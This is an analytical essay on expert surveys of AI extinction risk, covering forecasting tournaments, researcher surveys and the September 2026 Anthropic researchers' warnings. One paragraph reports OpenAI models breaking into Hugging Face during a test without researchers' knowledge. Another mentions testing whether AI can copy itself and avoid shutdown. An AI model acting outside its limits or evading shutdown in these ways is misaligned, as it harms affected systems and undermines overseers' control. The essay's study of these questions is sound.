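Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible reasons for the disagreement. The first, suggested by Alexander, was that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly. They found moderate evidence against it. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31. Members of the two groups met in pairs for video calls every two weeks, and moderators had them summarise each other's views, which they did well. Before the debate, the sceptics had read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history,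 and most had attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

However, the institute gave the sceptics reading from the other side but describes no matching programme for the concerned participants, who also spent less than half as much time on the project. The project is therefore good evidence that these sceptics would not change their minds after meeting the arguments, but weaker evidence about what would happen if worried experts spent 80 hours on the opposing arguments.

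The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the near future. To test it, participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these, then spent about an hour on each of the four most promising.

A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event happens by 2030. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results must average 25%, because someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. A comparable crux for a sceptic who starts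 at 1% would raise the estimate to about 3.4% or lower it to about 0.4%. At least half of each group had a question about this informative. A rise to 3.4% would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but leave it below every starting estimate in the concerned group.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group said they would worry less if it did not, so either answer should bring the groups closer. But for a typical pair of opponents, the expected gap would shrink only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. No event before 2030 seemed likely to settle most of the disagreement.

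The questions whose answers would most change the sceptics' views were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power, while for the concerned group they were about progress in aligning AI with human goals. Answers to more familiar questions, such as how much AI will change the economy in the next few years, would do little to change either group's views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be sensible deference to people they trust, who might have noticed something important, but it also means that each member's opinion partly depends on what the rest of the group thinks.

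Events close to what the sceptics asked for have happened since then. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. The models acted outside their limits, but it is not clear that they could survive and copy themselves on their own. It is unknown how the 11 sceptics would answer today.

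The third explanation, different expectations about the longer term, had the most support. Both groups were confident that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

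This answers the question that the tournament's accuracy check left open. The sceptics gave low estimates even though they expected advanced AI to arrive and didn't think it was centuries away. They thought that turning intelligence into control of the world would take hundreds of years longer.

The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, but also a halving of the population and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10, so the figures are not estimates of extinction alone. The sceptics did not think AI harmless, and several objected to the label. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned gave a median of 32% and the sceptics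 1%, so the difficulty of killing people in remote places does not explain the remaining gap either.

The fourth explanation was a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned reasoned from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and concluded that a less intelligent species is in trouble as soon as a more intelligent one appears. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor basis for forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues often saw such differences behind the arguments about AI, but could not measure how much they contributed to the gap between the two groups. The research has since appeared in a journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

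So there seem to be two recognisable ways of thinking about AI risk, and intelligent people can spend weeks considering the other one without adopting it. But a group of 22 hand-picked people cannot show whether most experts think in either of these ways.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's survey comes closer to answering that question, because he did not choose people for their views. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the work. Everyone had published at least one paper or spent at least a year in machine learning after their degree. Of the 111 who responded, 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire.

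The nine statements in the survey came from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the experts' main objections to worrying about AI, and turned the nine leading ones into statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People rated each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Field's two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, are sets of statements that people tended to accept or reject together.

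These groups of beliefs may not correspond to groups of people. The answers would be correlated even if opinion ran smoothly from very relaxed to very worried, with most researchers in the middle, because more relaxed researchers would tend to agree both that AI can be switched off and that the danger is overstated. To find separate camps, Field would have had to count how many respondents held most of one set of beliefs and few of the other, and he does not report that. He also chose the five statements in his diagram because they had the strongest correlations, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would with all nine.

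The published averages are at least as consistent with a range of views as with two opposing camps. Respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The average was 3.13, near the middle of the scale, and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 1.19. Two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale would have produced a standard deviation of 2, but camps at "agree" and "disagree" would have produced one of about 1, so the figures do not rule out a milder split.

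The safety researchers were the only clearly separate group, averaging 1.57 on the same statement, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But there were probably only seven of them, since all nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are what seven people would produce (1.57, for example, is 11 divided by 7).

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless credits Field's survey with identifying "two polarized camps", one with a low p(doom) and one with a high p(doom). Field's paper has "P(doom)" in its title but reports no respondent's probability of extinction. People who think of AI as a controllable tool may well give lower probabilities, but the survey cannot be used to check this.

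Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreement extended across the professions, averaging 4.71 among safety researchers, 3.95 among academics and 3.71 in industry. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. These results support the view that experts share a concern about AI risk, but the first statement is easy to accept because it leaves both "catastrophic" and the degree of concern undefined.

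### Does unfamiliarity make experts sceptical?

Field argues that experts disagree because many sceptics do not know the research. He asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that most AI systems would share certain sub-goals. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who said that they knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The share who had heard of it was therefore at least about 37%.

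People who knew the concepts were less sceptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to disagree that the risks are overstated, but the correlation between familiarity and agreement was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the differences in agreement.

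The safety researchers account for part of this link, because they know the vocabulary and are mostly worried. Only 23% of respondents, or about 20 to 25 people, were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% of them who agreed about the off switch were three or four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was too low. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still about half the figure for everyone else, but the comparison would depend on fewer than 20 people.

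Self-selection could explain the rest. Someone who finds the idea of an AI resisting shutdown plausible will probably read more about it than someone who finds it silly. Sceptics would then be unfamiliar with the terms because they were sceptical, and teaching them the vocabulary would change little. Some respondents may also have known the ideas without knowing the terms. Although 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

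Field's own experiment is a better test, because he randomly assigned what people read. Some got a passage by Stuart Russell, some an essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, some a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and some an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the first three readings should have raised concern more than the news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. The readings took less than five minutes and each group had only about 20 people, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

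The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours instead of five minutes, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. They were mostly superforecasters the institute had selected for their firm, well-argued doubts, so AI researchers who have never thought about the question might respond differently. Still, the two results together make it unlikely that a reading list would persuade most sceptics.

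Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning and engineering. A sceptic could also argue, then, that not knowing how AI systems work in practice could make people fearful just as easily as not knowing safety research could make them complacent. Respondents had gaps in their knowledge outside safety too. Some 41% had never heard of, or had only heard of, Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning. AI research is specialised enough that most experts will be unfamiliar with most of it.

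### A broader panel in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes technical and non-technical experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the field consisted of two confident camps, nearly all the variation should come from differences between experts. But the calculation covers all of LEAP's questions, most of which are about AI progress and its effects over years or decades. Experts could be more dogmatic about extinction.

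In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median forecast was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians, according to insider.gr, were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. The institute did not ask about extinction separately in these forecasts, but sudden extinction would also meet this definition, so a consistent forecaster can't consider it more likely than a catastrophe. The experts' median for sudden extinction from AI this century is therefore presumably 5% or less.

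The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is almost the same as the 2.13% in the 2022 tournament, but the experts' figure is less than half of the earlier 12%, despite four years of rapid progress in AI. Some experts may have become less worried, but the drop is more likely due to the institute recruiting different experts. The experts' figure was nearly six times the superforecasters' in the tournament and is about twice theirs in LEAP. The gap between experts and forecasters depends a great deal on which experts a study invites.

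The panel's answers also depended on how fast they were told to assume AI would develop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The same experts answered for both scenarios, and their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow one and 10% in the rapid one. Two people who agree on how dangerous a given AI would be can therefore still give risk estimates that differ fivefold if they disagree about when it will arrive.

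Compared with experts, superforecasters thought AI was less likely to kill a tenth of humanity but more likely to cause a smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35%. In their written explanations, some panellists argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a larger one could happen.

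These forecasts predate the Hugging Face incident and the autumn's other alarms. For more recent figures, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard in September on which four leading AI models estimate the same kinds of risk. The models search the web for evidence and submit a number with a short explanation. New forecasts are due every week, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). At the launch, the models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures were more than twice those of the human experts.

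The models' estimates also differed. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, although both could search the web. The headline figure can also change quickly. Less than two weeks after the launch, Tim Harford wrote in the Financial Times that the models' estimate for 2050 was under 5%, perhaps because the dashboard had updated since the launch.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasters now match the best human ones on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to unusual ones. A question about a catastrophe in 2100 is very unusual. The models have also learned from human writing, including decades of argument about p(doom), so their estimate is hardly an independent check on human opinion.

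Even specialists in forecasting can confuse extinction with catastrophe, as the launch announcement shows. It credits Dario Amodei with a 25% estimate of human extinction and contrasts this with the experts' estimates for an AI catastrophe, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. But Amodei's widely quoted estimate was for a civilisation-scale disaster, which need not mean extinction, and the dates differ too. Some of the apparent gap between Amodei and the experts therefore comes from comparing answers to different questions.

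Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and one of LEAP's advisers, thinks extinction is the wrong subject for this kind of exercise. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which he co-wrote, calls the panel extremely valuable but argues that no tested model or method supports any probability of extinction from AI. On this view, forecasts of cybercrime losses in 2031 can be checked and improved, but the 2023 project's figures of 0.12% and 20% are both guesses, and eight weeks of careful argument could not have changed that.

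## The survey in which 3% named existential risk

The best evidence that concern about extinction is a minority view comes from University College London (UCL). In the summer of 2024, researchers there asked thousands of people who work on AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. This result does not contradict the ESPAI median of 5%, because the two questions measure different things.

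### Who answered, and what they wrote

No ready-made list of AI researchers exists, so for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of the preprint site arXiv. They emailed a random 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors and sent two reminders, but offered no payment. The analysis includes 4,260 of the people who replied, 3,718 of whom wrote a response to the open question.

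This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys, as it includes scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. The questionnaire was only in English, although respondents worked in 92 countries.

The team tried sorting the answers with software, found the results unhelpful and sorted them by hand instead. A first pass through a tenth of the answers produced 65 categories, which the researchers reduced to 51 after discussion. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper does not report how often a second reader would have made the same choices, an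 omission that matters most for the small categories.

The table shows the five most common worries and a few others that relate to extinction. The answer counts are estimates based on the published percentages.

| Category | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 368 |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
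| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | 201 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 |
| Nothing | 1.4% | 52 |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 |

The team defined "existential risk" as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. This definition is broader than extinction, so fewer than 126 people may have meant that AI could kill all humans.

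### How far the 3% can stretch

Related categories may include some worries about extinction. The ESPAI questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, so the closest match in the UCL results is "existential risk" plus "disempowerment", which comes to at most 4.4%. Adding "alignment and control" and "advanced AI" brings the total to 10.4%.

That total assumes that no answer fell into more than one of the four categories. If they overlapped as much as possible, only 4.0% of people would have named any of them. The paper doesn't give the actual overlap, but it does give figures that show the overlap among the categories for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Those add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers named at least one of them. A similar overlap here would put the combined figure a little under 10%. It could well be lower,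 since an answer about a rogue AI that kills everyone fits two of the four categories.

The combined figure also includes answers that may not be about extinction. The paper's example of an "alignment and control" answer is about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests, which could describe software that approves loans. Its example for "advanced AI", "I think the most interesting one is AGI", barely expresses a worry. So probably between 3% and 10% of researchers worry most about something like extinction, and the share is nearer 3% if only explicit mentions count.

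However, no worry on the list was named by more than 11% of respondents. Reading the 3% as the share of AI researchers who worry about existential risk, as some people do, would also mean that 93% are not worried about jobs. Only 1.3% named environmental harm, and 0.9% named fraud. The published shares add up to about 137% across 50 categories, so the average category got less than 3%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, with a share slightly above the average. Its rank also depends on how finely the team divided the other worries. For instance, misinformation, manipulation and low-quality AI content are separate categories.

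The same survey shows that far fewer people report a given worry when they can name only one. Respondents could also tick any number of harms on a list, and Tech Brew (2025) reported those results a year before the paper came out. Misinformation and fake news worried 77% of them, the use of personal data without consent 65%, and cybercrime 59%. When they had to name one worry, 8.8% wrote about misinformation, 4.0% about privacy, and about 2% about security or fraud, though some who had cybercrime in mind may have written about malicious use instead.

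Only 8.8% of the AI researchers named misinformation, though 77% of the same people had said they were worried about it. Likewise, the 3.4% who named existential risk may not include everyone who worries about it. The share who worry isn't necessarily nine times as large, as it was for misinformation, because the ratio differs from one worry to the next.

### Why a median of 5% is compatible with 3%

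The UCL question shows which concern comes to mind first, not how likely the person thinks it is. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance may still name false information because they see it spread every day. Someone who gives extinction only a 1% chance may worry about it most because it would be so much worse than the other risks.

The ESPAI results show how one group of people could easily produce both figures. On the 2023 impact question, about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%. If a third of those people, and nobody else, had named extinction as their greatest worry, the UCL question would have produced a figure of about 3%, and the median probability would still have been 5%.

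In September 2026, AI Impacts published results from a newer ESPAI round, held in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general version of the question, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, so these are very likely the figures that Hanania cited. AI Impacts collected these answers about five months after the UCL survey closed. The UCL respondents, another large group of AI researchers that only partly overlaps with ESPAI's, hardly ever named this outcome as their greatest worry.

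Asking the same people both kinds of question would be better. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came close to this with 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, picked the three that concerned them most over the next five years, and estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

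The experts' ranking of top concerns differed from their ranking of expected severity. Overreliance on AI was eighth among top concerns but twentieth in severity. Competition between AI developers tied for the highest severity, and experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took new precautions, yet it was not among the five most common concerns. Although each expert could choose three risks, only 26.8% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the rankings may arise because different people answered, since experts estimated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the full list.

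A small poll from October 2026 has a similar result for a danger closer to extinction. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of them thought the main dangers came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. But 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. The poll is too small to be precise, and "a major risk to humanity" could mean many things, but it clearly shows that people can worry more about one danger and still take another seriously.

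Reports of the poll also differ on what researchers want done. Playtech's headline is that almost 40% want slower development of advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what seems to be the same poll and reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping it. Both can be true if the second figure also counts people who want a complete stop.

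The UCL survey shows that few AI researchers consider extinction their greatest worry. In that sense, concern about it is a minority view, and the field is not preoccupied with doom. This may help explain why researchers who give alarming probabilities in surveys behave so calmly. But the survey can't show that most of them think the risk is negligible, because nobody asked them how large it was.

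### Who named existential risk

The paper compares the worries of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable with those of respondents who did not. 51% agreed that it was inevitable and 24% disagreed. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, though the questionnaire did not define the term. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The latter group was more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

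This looks a little like the two outlooks that Field found, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who don't expect AGI have little reason to fear that it will escape control, and they have good reason to be annoyed by talk of it. But only a small minority of either group named existential risk. About 95% of the people who think AGI is coming named something else, and they were much more likely than others to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

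O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. There is good evidence for the first claim, since most of the respondents' worries are about how people use AI and what happens as a result. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the finding that half of respondents think AGI is inevitable. A researcher can expect very powerful AI and still worry more, for now, about fake videos.

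Karanam notes that academics and people in industry named existential risk about equally often, and takes this as a sign that the language has spread from a niche in Silicon Valley into the mainstream. That conclusion seems too broad to draw from 126 answers, but the similar rates do count against the idea that the worry is confined to one kind of employer.

### Is it a mistake to ask for a probability?

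The UCL team deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. In its view, asking researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. It also objects that whoever writes the question has already chosen the danger, so respondents cannot say that something else concerns them more, and that a single published number hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts, which chose the ESPAI questions, focuses on existential risk.

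Van Erven, who regretted taking part in ESPAI, went further in Scientific American, calling vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that distracts from more urgent problems. Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She thinks surveys need not focus only on that question, but at least one should ask it.

A question about extinction alone can't show how extinction compares with other worries, and readers of the 5% headlines could easily have assumed that it was experts' greatest worry. AI Impacts also asked about everyday harms, but those results got much less attention. The UCL question had the advantage of not suggesting an answer.

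The complaint about hidden uncertainty is much weaker. It is true of a headline that gives only the median, but the full ESPAI results show the disagreement clearly. An open question about people's greatest worry shows which subjects they think of, but not how sure they are about any of them. Two people who write "job losses" might put the chance of extinction at 0% and 30%. Asking for "one thing" also frames the answers, because a person with several serious worries has to leave out all but one or combine them in a single answer.

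O'Donovan and colleagues also say that their results support a theory from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it. Their respondents had varied worries, but variety is poor evidence of uncertainty, because a group can have many different worries and be confident about every one of them.

AI Impacts defends asking for guesses even when they are probably not reliable forecasts. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true, it could reasonably reassure the public, so it is useful to learn that it is false. Policy-makers also have to guess. Anyone who decides to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is already relying on a guess about how much harm it will do, and it is better to decide with the guesses of many informed people in view than with the unstated guess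 of whoever is in charge.

The UCL result doesn't undermine the first of these arguments, which requires only that a substantial number of researchers worry about extinction, not that it be their greatest worry. AI Impacts accepts that the argument doesn't justify relying much on the exact numbers. The two methods would work best together. Surveyors could ask respondents for their greatest worry before showing them the word "extinction", and then ask for a probability.

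### 7.6% or 4%

AI Impacts also criticises how the UCL team carried out its survey. It puts the survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. The UCL paper reports 7.6%. Both figures for the UCL survey are correct because they count people at different stages.

| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
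| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The comparison with 15% is therefore a little unfair. The 5.3% who finished the UCL survey correspond to the 14% who reached the last question in ESPAI. The UCL percentages are also based on everyone on the mailing list, including people whose addresses no longer worked, whom AI Impacts left out. Some of those people had last posted a paper in 2020 and had probably changed jobs since. The ESPAI response rate was still clearly higher, as expected given that AI Impacts paid people, but it had fallen to 10% by December 2024.

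AI Impacts also objected that the UCL team had apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and that its choice of whom to survey was not transparent. It was responding to the team's first publication, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The 2026 paper addresses most of this by explaining how the team built its mailing list and that the analysis kept only people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. AI Impacts later had to exclude a larger share of its own replies, 23%. According to Portfolio, it received 2,052 responses in the 2024 ESPAI round and analysed 1,580, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

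AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. But the UCL team had already collected 4,260 usable responses that summer, and the 2023 ESPAI round was also larger.

The part of the criticism that still holds is that the UCL team did little to reduce non-response bias and did not measure it. The team accepts in the paper that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. This is a real problem for most of the survey's percentages, but it matters less for the 3.4%, because the true share would be small even if the bias were strong. If researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6%. If they were a third as likely, it would be just under 10%. If they were more likely to reply than their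 colleagues, as AI Impacts thinks safety researchers are in its own survey, the true share would be below 3.4%.

### How "most worried" became "worried"

The UCL team itself began to change the wording. The paper's results section correctly states that 3% of researchers were *most* worried about existential risk, but the abstract says that only 3% "prioritise existential risks", which suggests an opinion about where effort should go. Someone can personally worry most about misinformation and still want governments to work on preventing extinction.

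The title of Karanam's article makes a stronger claim. It follows the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI with the answer "Our survey suggests not". Karanam is much more careful in the text, writing that 3% were most worried about the existential threat and warning that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group wrote about the control or alignment of advanced AI. But the survey can't answer the question in the title, because respondents weren't asked whether they were concerned about existential risk.

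Wider coverage followed in the spring of 2026. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), from a website that comments on AI news, reports that Nature discussed the figure on 21 April in Elizabeth Gibney's article "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" Whether the warnings are realistic depends on how likely the danger is, and the 3% figure doesn't show that it is either likely or unlikely.

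Intelligibberish's own headline changes "most worried" to "worry", although the subheading correctly says that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their top concern. Further down, the article raises the possibility that the 3% are right and "everyone else is asleep", which treats the other 97% as unconcerned. It also calls the respondents the people who actually build the systems, although more than three-quarters of them worked in universities or research organisations. Near the end, the article rightly points out that a person can think catastrophic risk worth studying while ranking it well below misinformation, which is enough to show that the headline is wrong.

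This mistake resembles Decrypt's, which turned a median probability of 5% into a share of researchers. Here a writer treated the share of researchers whose biggest worry is existential risk as the share who worry about it at all. Both errors make researchers look almost unanimously calm when their opinions are mixed. An accurate headline would be only a few words longer, such as "3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their biggest worry about AI".

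### What three other surveys asked

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other recent surveys that come up in the same debate. The results they report include neither a probability of extinction nor a ranking of it against other worries.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people about the direction of research for a 2025 report on the state of the field. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a judgement about one route to AGI, and someone who expects a different route to succeed could still give extinction a high probability, though sceptics can use the result to argue that the danger is far off. When asked to choose, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That is a preference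 for caution, but few people would choose an unacceptable balance, and we can't tell from the result which risks the respondents had in mind.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts and compared their answers with the public's. It asked how positive they felt about AI's effects on various parts of society and who should govern AI. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. ESPAI respondents also combined optimism about AI with a desire for protection against it.

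Luye Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists how they saw the technology's risks and benefits to society, and their survey has the most bearing on the two-camp reading. They used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were simply positive, 9.5% were sceptical, and 28.8% had views the researchers called ambiguous. Among the public, only 21.2% saw both high risks and high benefits.

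The largest group of AI scientists was both optimistic and pessimistic, which suggests that the field isn't divided into optimists and pessimists. ESPAI found the same mixture of hope and worry in 2023. But the method sorts people into groups even when their opinions vary gradually, so the percentages don't necessarily show the sizes of real factions. The "high risks" were also risks to society in general, so a scientist could be in the largest group because of concerns about job losses and disinformation, without having considered extinction.

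## The warnings by Anthropic researchers in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that can improve itself. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike made a very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views.

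Earlier headlines about expert opinion summarised hundreds or thousands of anonymous survey answers. The September 2026 headlines were based on a handful of short posts by named people, which should have been much easier to report correctly.

### What the researchers wrote

In his most quoted sentence, Coxon described other people's beliefs, writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes the posts at length, including his remark that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That remark weakens his claim about those who build AI, because by his own account many of them do not feel the danger he describes.

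Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better versions of themselves.

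Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing very capable models, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

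| Who wrote it | Whose belief | Outcome | Probability | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | People building AI | AI kills everyone | None, "could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | "We" | AI kills all humans | None, "could" | None |
| Hubinger | His own | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | The next decade |
| Marks | AI developers | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | None, "could" | The next few years |

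Only one of the four claims includes a probability, and it is also the only one in which a person speaks just for himself. The claims about groups all use the word "could", which someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can accept as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

Hubinger's estimate is much higher than the typical one in surveys. Experts on the LEAP panel, surveyed a few months earlier, gave a median probability of 2% to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gives at least five times that probability to a far worse event, about 14 years sooner. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, made his figure look more ordinary by comparing it with the 2022 ESPAI survey, where the median on the loss-of-control question was 10%. But that question has no time limit and covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction.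 A respondent could have answered 10% because they thought people might lose control in 2150 and live on under machine rule, while disagreeing with Hubinger about both the timing and the outcome.

### Hinton's answer, and his caveat

The next day Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he accepted the figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," and immediately added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

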